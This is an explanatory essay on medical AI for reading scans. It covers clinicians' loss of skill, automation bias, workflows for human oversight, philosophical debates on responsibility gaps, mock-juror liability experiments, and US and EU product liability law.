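A doctor who supervises AI needs to be able to do the task without it, and using AI may weaken that ability. Four centres in Poland introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, discussed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, covered only colonoscopies performed without AI. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. If a radiologist lost the same proportion of her ability, about a fifth, she would find seven of the ten missed bleeds instead of nine.

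The study is observational, so AI may not have caused the decline. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods, that it is unclear how the later ones came to be examined without AI, and that the study does not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference cannot explain the decline. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the decline may have done patients little harm. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have concentrated less when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

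A clinic might accept some loss of skill if its doctors find more adenomas with AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. But that gain does not help a supervising doctor, whose job is to find what the AI missed.

### Which remedies work

A direct test did not favour the most obvious remedy, which is for doctors to read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows* (2026), randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a language model's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing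 the model's analysis first was better by about nine points. However, the model was usually right, so being swayed by it usually helped. The trial does not show which order protects patients when the AI is wrong.

The order also influenced the model. In a sample of cases where it had seen the doctor's three initial diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had answered first. Neither a doctor nor a model can give an independent second opinion after seeing the first.

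Having the doctor read before she sees the model's answer is also not enough if she can then change her own answer without a record. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study abandoned about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong. A hospital can prevent unrecorded changes by saving the first reading and sending disagreements to another radiologist. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that adding the best product to the first reader in Stockholm would have raised the share of bleeds found from 86.4% to 96.0%, about what a specialist's second reading achieved. They assumed that doctors would accept every correct flag and dismiss every false one, but the experiments on overriding make that doubtful. Reading twice also takes longer, as the psychologist Michael Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026).

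Some direct evidence supports showing doctors how uncertain a recommendation is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors trained in AI received ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three. One group also saw the model's general record on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, which summarised how accurate three other language models judged the recommendation to be. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, however, the AI also showed its uncertainty, as a probability, and the radiologists did worse when it was unsure. Doctors may find a separate warning easier to use than a probability they have to combine with their own estimate. But the warning would not help with a bleed that the checking models also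 missed.

The evidence for training is weaker. All the doctors in the trial with 44 participants had taken the same course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped, only that it did not make them immune to the system's errors. Practice with feedback might work better, but a radiologist who wrongly signs off "no bleed" seldom learns of the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more patients would benefit from a doctor with AI if doctors combined the evidence correctly, so training that taught them to do this would be valuable.

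Giving doctors more time may reduce the size of their mistakes more than the number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, where 25% was the threshold that mattered. In 560 assessments with AI, they moved to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and 38 of those moves turned a right answer into a wrong one. Such errors occurred in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the estimates were further off when the pathologists had to hurry. The researchers had too little data for a formal test. Hospitals may also be reluctant to give doctors that time. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) warn that hospitals may use whatever time AI saves to treat more patients, because it is easier to count patients than to measure care.

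Dividing the cases makes better use of a radiologist's time than asking her to check everything. Suppose again that eight of the ten missed bleeds were among 500 cleared scans with scores just under the cut-off. If the hospital sends her only those 500, without the software's results, and she catches 90% of the bleeds, she finds 7.2 on average, or one for every 69 scans, which takes about ten hours of reading. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that most cases were best left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using AI.

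The division works only if the software's mistakes cluster near the cut-off. No one would look at the other 8,330 scans, two of which show a bleed that the software missed with high confidence. The hospital could have a radiologist read a random sample of them, which would help her keep up her skill and might eventually reveal a pattern in the software's mistakes.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

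In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies demand. He also argues that the policies make it seem acceptable to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to a human who is supposed to catch the mistakes. Requiring oversight can therefore do more harm than good if a regulator would have rejected the software without it.

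A hospital could easily make the mistake Green describes. Suppose its managers would never let the software clear scans alone, because it misses 10 bleeds in 200, but approve it once a radiologist must sign off on each result. If she catches four of the ten, six patients still go home with a bleed, and the managers may believe the problem is solved.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. This would shift the burden of proof from the individual supervisor to the institution that appoints her, but Green does not want to remove people and leave the algorithms in place.

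Defenders of oversight can correctly reply that supervision sometimes works very well, as it did in Moscow, and that catching four bleeds is better than catching none. But without counting, nobody could have known how well the Moscow radiologists would do, so their success supports Green's demand for evidence. The comparison with catching none also assumes that the hospital would have used the software anyway. If it would otherwise have kept independent reading, the rule has made patients less safe.

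Another reply is that a human supervisor is there to answer to patients as well as to catch mistakes. That is a good reason to have a doctor who can explain why the man was sent home, but it does not justify telling him that a radiologist has checked his scan if she has barely looked at it. Green's argument is also easier to act on in medicine than in much of government, because a hospital can eventually find out whether most patients had a bleed, while it is hard to say whether an official was right to overrule an algorithm about bail.

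### Which arrangement gives the doctor control

One test of a doctor's control is whether her answer would have been different if the scan had been different. It usually would have been if she read the scan independently, before seeing the software's result. A radiologist who reports "no bleed" this way would probably have reported a bleed if one had been visible. She keeps that control if her first reading stays on the record and someone else looks at the scan when she and the software disagree.

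Under sign-off, a radiologist who catches 40% of the bleeds the system misses would have given the same answer in the other 60% whether or not the patient was bleeding. She may still have enough control to deserve blame if she was careless. Fischer and Ravizza, for example, require only that she would have responded to a good reason in some situation. But that much control is too little to protect the patient. The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment did badly even though they were experienced and knew that researchers were tracking their eyes. The hospital has more control, because it decides what the radiologist sees first and how long she has.

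When the system reads scans autonomously, doctors have no control over the readings because they don't see the scans. The hospital still controls the cut-off and which scans go to a radiologist. If it divides the cases well, patients may be safer than they would be if doctors signed off on the system's readings as a formality.

A hospital that prefers to have radiologists sign off on the system's readings can test whether they catch its errors by slipping old scans with known bleeds into the queue, labelled "no bleed", and counting how many they catch. Airports test their screeners in much the same way, with images of weapons. If the radiologists catch about as many bleeds as they do when reading alone, sign-off is working.

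## Whether anyone is responsible when no one could have foreseen the error

A hospital can test its software, measure how often its radiologists catch the software's errors, and still send home a man who dies from a bleed the software missed. If everyone took reasonable care and no one could have known the software would fail on his scan, it may seem that no one is responsible for his death. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether these "responsibility gaps" exist and whether they are a reason to keep machines out of life-and-death decisions.

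### Matthias on control and foresight

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual view that responsibility requires control and knowledge, and from how people apply this view to ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and anyone who uses it as specified takes control of it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

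Machines that learn disrupt this division. When programmers write every rule, they can find a faulty one and correct it. Training a neural network instead adjusts numerical weights until the network's answers match a set of examples. The programmer cannot inspect directly what it has learned and can only test it. Some machines also keep learning in use, partly by making mistakes. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but could not have predicted this wait.

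Another of Matthias's examples is software that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to overlook a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if the machine's limits were clear beforehand. Having an expert confirm every diagnosis would defeat the machine's purpose, which is to work where there are no experts. He thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, and so faces a growing class of harms for which nobody is responsible.

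The argument applies better to the elevator than to the scan reader. If software stays fixed after its sale, and the patients and scanners are like those in the tests, its makers can estimate how many bleeds it will miss, though not which ones. Matthias rejects this kind of reply in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But a driver who runs red lights doesn't know whom she will hit either, and she is to blame because she took an unreasonable risk. The hospital's risk may be reasonable. If so, nobody deserves blame for the man's death, because the risk was worth taking, not because nobody foresaw the death.

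Matthias also accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss. Learning machines would make such cases more common.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the gap to argue against using certain machines at all. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It made no targeting error and acted for reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial.

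Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned so much from experience that its choices no longer reflect their work. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer is not to blame either, because the officer did not control a machine that chose its own targets. The machine cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer, so there is nobody left to hold responsible. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, which is the least respect we owe an enemy. He allows for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

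Sparrow also makes a concession that matters for medicine. If a weapon is autonomous only in that people cannot reliably predict what it will hit, the officer is responsible for using it, just as he is for firing artillery shells that may land off target. The officer escapes responsibility only if the machine is autonomous in some stronger sense. Sparrow likens such machines to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be held responsible for them. This comparison partly weakens his argument, since few people think a commander who sends children into battle is less to blame for what they do.

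### The same elimination in a hospital

Suppose the software read the man's scan by itself overnight. The software is the easiest to rule out, because current software is not a fitting target of blame. The developer tested it carefully, published its error rates and could not have predicted this error. The radiologist never saw the scan, and even if she had been required to sign off on it, she might have studied it and still missed the bleed because it was too faint. The emergency doctor found nothing alarming when she examined the man, and she knew the software was very rarely wrong when it reported a scan as clear.

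A doctor may be blameless even if he suspected the correct diagnosis. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks that a tumour may be malignant. His software, which has a better record than he does, classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the software and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Trusting his own judgement would have saved this patient, but routinely trusting it over the software might have harmed more patients than it helped.

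That leaves the hospital, for which the argument by elimination is weakest. Its managers could not have known that the software would miss this man's bleed, but they knew that it would miss about one bleed in 20 and decided to let it read scans alone. Like artillery, the software is unpredictable but has no aims of its own that could come between the managers' decision and the result, so Sparrow's concession applies to it. Much the same is true of the developer, which chose the cut-off.

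Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that people can be responsible without controlling the particular harm. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave a certain order, and would not occur if she didn't give it. An officer who sends a drone to attack legitimate targets across a large region controls whether anyone there faces the risk, but not whether the drone bombs one particular building, because it might have bombed another. Similarly, a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives cannot excuse himself by saying that he didn't choose which one.

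A person can be responsible for a risk without deserving blame. Himmelreich imagines the head of a mountain rescue service who sends rangers to save an injured climber, although everyone knows the attempt is dangerous. If the climber and a ranger die, she has to answer for her decision, but she may have done nothing wrong.

His argument needs adjusting for hospitals, because he limits it to cases where using the machine carries a risk of harm and not using it carries none. Hospitals face a risk either way, since radiologists miss bleeds too. Some patients will go home with a missed bleed whichever the hospital uses, but it controls how many do and, to some extent, which ones. It therefore owes the widow an explanation of why it exposed her husband to the software's risk rather than the radiologist's. If the software misses half as many bleeds as a radiologist would, as in the earlier example,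 the hospital has a good explanation. A hospital that never compared the two risks has none, even if its software happens to be better.

### What is left of the gap

Other philosophers resist the idea of a responsibility gap. Lang and colleagues count Daniel Tigard among those who trace a machine's errors back to responsible people. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) is more optimistic than Matthias or Sparrow and raises two challenges for the pessimists. Anyone who worries about gaps needs to say when they occur and why they are bad.

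Under Himmelreich's definition, a machine's action leaves a responsibility gap only if no one is responsible for it and a human who had done the same thing would have been. If the man's bleed was too faint for anyone to see, a careful radiologist would also have had an excuse, so there is no gap. If the software missed a large bleed that any competent radiologist would have noticed, a radiologist who missed it would have been to blame, but with the software there may be no one to blame. Such cases may not be rare. In the Stockholm study, the doctors had caught more than half of the bleeds that the best product missed, though missing one of those would not always have been careless. The hospital can still answer for using the software, so the remaining gap is in blame.

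Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller doubt that such a gap is a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if it reduced the overall risk and its makers kept the risk to each person as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what counts as reasonable care in designing and using AI. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to settle the standard of care, but it gives no reason to think that someone must always be to blame.

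*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". In a hospital, the first could describe a case where investigators cannot find out whether the scanner, the software or a person caused an error, and the second a case where a radiologist has to answer for reports she had no time to check. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) argues that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility and not in any advanced technology. The brain-scan case partly supports this, since patients died of errors that were nobody's fault long before software read scans.

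### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that even software that doesn't learn can contribute to them. The examples below apply their categories to the hospital.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The software misses an obvious bleed, though everyone took reasonable care in choosing and using it |
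| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision | The emergency doctor cannot tell the widow why the scan seemed clear |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its conduct to citizens | A state hospital cannot say how often the software fails because the developer keeps the results secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | Nobody thinks it is their job to trace the patients whom the software cleared |

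Their "moral accountability" is close to what Himmelreich calls answerability. Some causes are much older than AI. In any large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a bad result, so no one deserves much of the blame. Other causes are commercial. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors that could not or would not explain failures in the welfare allocation systems they had supplied to American states.

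A remedy for one gap may not close another. Software that could explain its results might help the emergency doctor talk to the widow, but it would not give anyone the job of counting missed bleeds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want designers to consider the people and machines together, so that the whole system responds to human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in charge.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

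Some philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame but ask people to take responsibility anyway. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Trystan Goetze compares the makers and users of an automated system to the parents of a child who has misbehaved. We don't blame the parents as if they had misbehaved themselves, but we expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. Goetze calls this relationship *moral entanglement*. It exists where part of a person's identity is tied to someone or something else, as a developer's professional identity is tied to the software.

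This applies better than Sparrow's comparison with grown-up children to software that scores head scans, because such software never becomes responsible for itself. But Goetze also says that developers should replace a system whose decisions no one can explain. If the replacement would miss twice as many bleeds, switching to it hardly seems like taking responsibility for patients.

Lang and colleagues propose *shared responsibilisation*, adapting a term from the philosopher John Danaher. Doctors and hospitals would explain the software's results and make amends for harm, while developers would try to anticipate its errors and prevent them from recurring. All of them chose to make or use a tool knowing that they would not understand its mistakes. Lang and colleagues say it would be wrong to refuse to take responsibility, although no one could be blamed for refusing.

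That combination is puzzling. If a hospital refused to tell the widow what had happened, most people would blame it. Giubilini takes a simpler approach in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, and suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals obligations health professionals have independently of AI. On this view, a hospital that explains a death to the family is doing its ordinary job. The apology Lang and colleagues suggest for the radiologist also goes too far, because in it he tells the patient that he has failed in his duty. If he was right to defer to the software, he can truthfully say that he relied on it, that it was wrong and that he is sorry.

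Another proposal is for one person to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and would let someone of sufficiently high standing accept it for autonomous weapons. A head of radiology who was accountable for every report the software filed would be in a similar position. This makes most sense if she also has the power to restrict the software or switch it off.

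### What doctors and makers owe each other

Responsibility is harder to share when developers can push it onto doctors. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, point out that developers sell software on the grounds that it can do what doctors cannot, while insisting that the doctor makes the final decision. The doctor must then spot errors in a system she uses only because it is supposed to outperform her. They argue that developers should share the moral responsibility, partly because this would make developers think harder about safety.

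In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) suggest dividing responsibility by a *principle of confidence*. People who work together, such as a surgical team, may assume that the others are doing their duty unless there are clear signs otherwise. A doctor could therefore rely on software that its makers had tested and certified, but she would have to question it if the hospital used it for an unauthorised purpose or if its results began to look very different from usual.

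They also list the people whose mistakes could lead one system for analysing brain images to miss a diagnosis, including the scanner's manufacturer, the supplier of the image-processing software, the researchers who decided which measurements mattered and the programmers. With a neural network, the list also includes the people who chose the training data. If an investigation showed that the developer had trained the hospital's software on hardly any examples of small bleeds and had never checked how it handled them, the error would no longer look unforeseeable. Some apparent gaps in responsibility may therefore be cases that nobody has investigated.

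The principle of confidence protects doctors better than it protects patients, because a wrong "no bleed" usually comes with no warning sign. Verdicchio and Perin also think confidence is imprudent when the software is opaque, so the doctor should make her own diagnosis. Most software that reads scans is opaque, so this removes most of the relief the principle was meant to offer. It would be more useful to let confidence depend on whether the makers and the hospital had measured the error rates.

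### Whether a gap can be a good thing

Danaher sees some value in responsibility gaps when doctors face tragic choices, in which every option has a moral cost, as when two patients need the only free bed in intensive care. Handing the choice to a machine could spare a doctor years of guilt. Mainz, who defended medical AI against Hatherley, argues with Lauritz Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person even if it causes no distress. This would be a reason to welcome some gaps outside tragic choices too.

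A head scan has a right answer, so reading one is not a tragic choice, but a careful radiologist who misses a bleed may still suffer for it. Sparing her that suffering benefits staff, but it harms patients if nobody then feels obliged to prevent the next error. Susienka would add that doctors owe it to their patients to bear the weight of some decisions. The case for welcoming gaps in responsibility is therefore much stronger for blame than for the other three kinds in the table.

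### After an error that was nobody's fault

Blame concerns whether anyone deserves censure for a past death. *Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to bring something about, such as preventing the next death. The person with this duty may not be the person to blame, because whoever is best placed to prevent the next death may have had nothing to do with the last one.

Hospitals already deal with harm that is nobody's fault. Lang and colleagues mention a dye used in surgery that caused extreme reactions in 1% to 3% of patients in one study. If a patient with no known allergy reacts badly, there is no point in looking for a culprit, because no one could have foreseen that this patient would react. The staff still have to treat the reaction, tell the patient what happened and record the allergy. If another surgeon later gives the same patient the dye without checking the record, that surgeon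 is to blame, because the record made the second reaction foreseeable.

A New York hospital took a similar approach after wrongly discharging a 12-year-old boy, who died soon afterwards in 2012 of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital introduced a new discharge policy and required staff to complete more checklists before sending patients home. Someone may have been at fault, but the new rules could protect other patients either way. Lang and colleagues think the hospital also owed the change to the boy and his family as a way of making amends.

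They doubt that hospitals can learn from the errors of opaque software in this way, since no one can find out why it missed a particular cancer or instruct it not to do so again. This seems too pessimistic. A hospital that cannot correct the software can still change which scans the software reads. In the earlier example of patients with past brain surgery, the hospital could notice the pattern without understanding the software, and send those patients' scans to a radiologist.

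The developer can do even more. A tired radiologist's lapse affects her own patients, but software may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. If the developer has a duty to collect reports of missed bleeds and warn its other customers, investigating one death could protect patients at other hospitals.

When an error is nobody's fault, medicine therefore needs forward-looking duties more than someone to blame. Blaming the emergency doctor for the man's death would not change how the software scores the next scan, and it might discourage her colleagues from reporting errors that others could learn from.

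Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can routinely avoid blame have less reason to be careful. That is a good reason to blame people who neglect their forward-looking duties, and to make clear in advance who has them. Otherwise a hospital that never followed up the patients it sent home could keep calling every missed bleed unforeseeable. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act that culpably leaves someone less able to know what they are doing, and choosing not to count the missed bleeds would be a clear example. If the hospital does count them, learns that the software often fails after brain surgery and still leaves those scans to it, someone will be to blame for the next such patient's death.

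## How blame and legal liability are assigned

The man's widow can sue even if philosophers disagree about who was to blame. A court then has to decide who pays her, if anyone, and in American malpractice trials a jury usually makes that decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most cases settle out of court and out of the public record. But lawyers consider what a jury would do when they negotiate settlements, so what ordinary people think of doctors who use AI affects these cases too.

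### What mock jurors think of the radiologist

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two invented lawsuits, one over a radiologist's failure to spot bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other over a missed abnormality in a patient's chest. Some participants read a version without AI. In the other versions, the radiologist had used AI, which had either found the problem or also missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

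In the bleeding case, 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist when AI had found the bleed, compared with 50.0% when AI had missed it too and about 56% when there was no AI. The difference between 50% and 56% could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether agreeing with the software helped the radiologist. Contradicting software that was right clearly hurt her, and Bernstein and colleagues concluded that jurors judge radiologists more harshly for missing something AI had found.

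Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic", which may partly explain the jurors' reaction, but the reaction is also partly reasonable. If software found the bleed, the bleed was detectable, and the radiologist had a warning that she chose to dismiss. How bad that choice was depends on how often such warnings are false. In the invented hospital, 980 of the 1,170 flags are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag after a careful look is usually right, but the jurors see only the case in which she was wrong.

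Telling jurors about error rates changed their verdicts. When AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding against the radiologist fell from half to a third if participants knew the AI's false omission rate. According to Bernstein, people who know that AI makes mistakes are also more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. The invented software is wrong about 1 in 883 of the patients it clears and misses 1 in 20 of the patients who are bleeding. Both figures describe the same ten mistakes but may leave a jury with different impressions, which gives lawyers a reason to argue about which one the jury hears.

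*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports a follow-up experiment that varied when the radiologist saw the AI's result. In the case it describes, a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke needed a CT scan before doctors could safely give a drug that dissolves clots. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug, which worsened the bleed and caused permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

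| Version of the brain-bleed case | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no AI | 56% |
| First experiment: AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| First experiment: AI missed it too, jurors knew its false omission rate | about 33% |
| First experiment: AI found the bleed | 73% |
| Follow-up: AI found it, one reading | 75% (106 of 142) |
| Follow-up: AI found it, two readings | 53% (74 of 140) |

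Two readings therefore brought blame back to about the level in the version without AI (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). This gives hospitals a legal reason to prefer independent reading. However, the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. A hospital could add a quick first reading mainly to protect itself from lawsuits, and this might do little for patients. The follow-up also does not show whether a second reading reduces blame when the AI misses the bleed, as it did with the man in the emergency department.

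Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, warns of another danger: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who fears this can protect herself by accepting every flag, but healthy patients who were flagged will then have unnecessary scans and worry.

The participants read a short description online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. They judged only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, so the follow-up cannot show how people would divide blame among her, the hospital and the developer.

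### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of a highly automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator tends to take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when a misleading indicator light led operators to believe that an open valve was shut. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving surprised pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that public attention settled on those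 mistakes and moved away from the designers and managers who had made them likely.

Signing the report could put a radiologist in the same position. The hospital decides that she sees the tool's "no bleed" result first and has a minute per scan, and the developer sets the cut-off, but her name is on the report. Contracts can place even more of the responsibility on doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That outcome may be fair if a doctor could have checked the tool's result, but if she had no practical way to do so, the agreement gave her a responsibility she could not carry out.

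### Negligence and the brain scan

Most claims against doctors and hospitals are for *negligence*. Details vary by country, but a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard the law expects, and thereby caused the harm. Participants in the follow-up experiment received a typical statement of the standard: a radiologist must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances.

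The emergency doctor owed the man a duty of care. The court would ask whether competent emergency doctors would have sent him home after a normal examination and a clear scan, or ordered another test for a headache like his. Under sign-off, a radiologist who confirmed "no bleed" after five seconds would probably have fallen below the standard, while one who studied every image and missed a bleed too faint to see would not. Under autonomous reading, there is no radiologist to sue, so the widow's best claim is probably against the hospital. She could argue, for example, that it never tested the software on its own patients, or that it left high-risk scans to software at night to save money.

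She would still have to prove causation, usually by showing that proper care would more likely than not have saved her husband. Her case would therefore depend heavily on how often radiologists catch bleeds that software misses. Suppose the court decides that the hospital should have had a radiologist read his scan independently. If radiologists reading alone catch 90% of the software's misses, one would probably have caught his bleed. The doctors in the Stockholm study caught 59% of the bleeds that the best product missed, which would be just enough. But if the court decides that sign-off would have been adequate care, and radiologists catch only 40% of the software's misses under sign-off, the radiologist would probably have missed the bleed too. The hospital could then win even though it was careless. The weaker the supervision the law requires, the easier it is for a hospital to argue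 that omitting it made no difference.

Some American states soften this rule by allowing compensation for a lost chance of survival. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, declined to do so in a 2005 case about a late cancer diagnosis.

The standard of care will also change as more doctors use AI. David Simon, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics (2025), expects this to happen gradually, specialty by specialty. If software becomes a normal part of reading head scans, a hospital that doesn't use it may have to explain why. Simon adds that smaller practices could suffer if courts expect them to have the same tools as wealthy health systems.

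### When software counts as defective

*Product liability* requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless, which helps her when everyone seems to have taken reasonable care, as in the previous section. She must still prove a defect, and a wrong result is not necessarily a defect. If the developer said that its software misses 5% of bleeds, and it does miss 5%, the software is performing as promised even when it misses the man's bleed.

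American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. The hospital's copy of the software matched every other copy, so it had no manufacturing defect. The widow could attack the design by arguing that the cut-off was too high. In an earlier example, a lower cut-off would have caught six more bleeds but raised a thousand more false alarms, or about 167 for each extra bleed caught. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have accepted that trade-off. A claim about warnings would be simpler to prove if, for instance, company emails showed that the developer knew its software was bad at finding small bleeds and said nothing.

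Three features of American law make such claims harder. Courts have often doubted whether software is a "product". Makers of medical products can also usually satisfy their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor is expected to use her own judgement. That reasoning fits autonomous reading badly, since no doctor looks at the images. Federal approval also sometimes blocks claims under state law, which is called *preemption*. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred most such claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. But most AI devices were cleared through an easier route, by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, and a 1996 ruling generally allows lawsuits over those.

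Some clinical software never goes through FDA review. Under guidance the agency updated in January 2026, software falls outside its device rules if a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026). Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) describes a widely used sepsis prediction model that was subject only to hospitals' own oversight and missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside test. If a patient sued over such a miss, neither the developer nor the patient's lawyers would have an FDA review to cite.

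### The new European rules

The European Union has settled some of these questions in the claimant's favour. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, however careful the maker was. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If the hospital installed its software before then, the widow would have to rely on the 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software counted as a product.

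The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim involving an opaque system. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

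Two other provisions deal directly with the moral crumple zone. A maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a licence agreement like the one in Alabama would not by itself defeat the widow's claim. A maker also owes her full compensation if its defective product helped cause the harm, even if a careless radiologist contributed. The maker may be able to recover part of the money from the radiologist's employer later.

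Under the directive, developers are liable for a missed bleed only if their software was defective, and a court may find that nobody is entitled to expect software to catch every bleed. Developers can also avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, though countries may restrict this defence. The directive usually doesn't apply to the hospital, because it did not make the software. National law still governs claims against hospitals and doctors. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

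The EU's AI Act regulates how hospitals use high-risk systems but does not provide compensation for patients. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. According to Cognizant's summary of Article 26, hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year.

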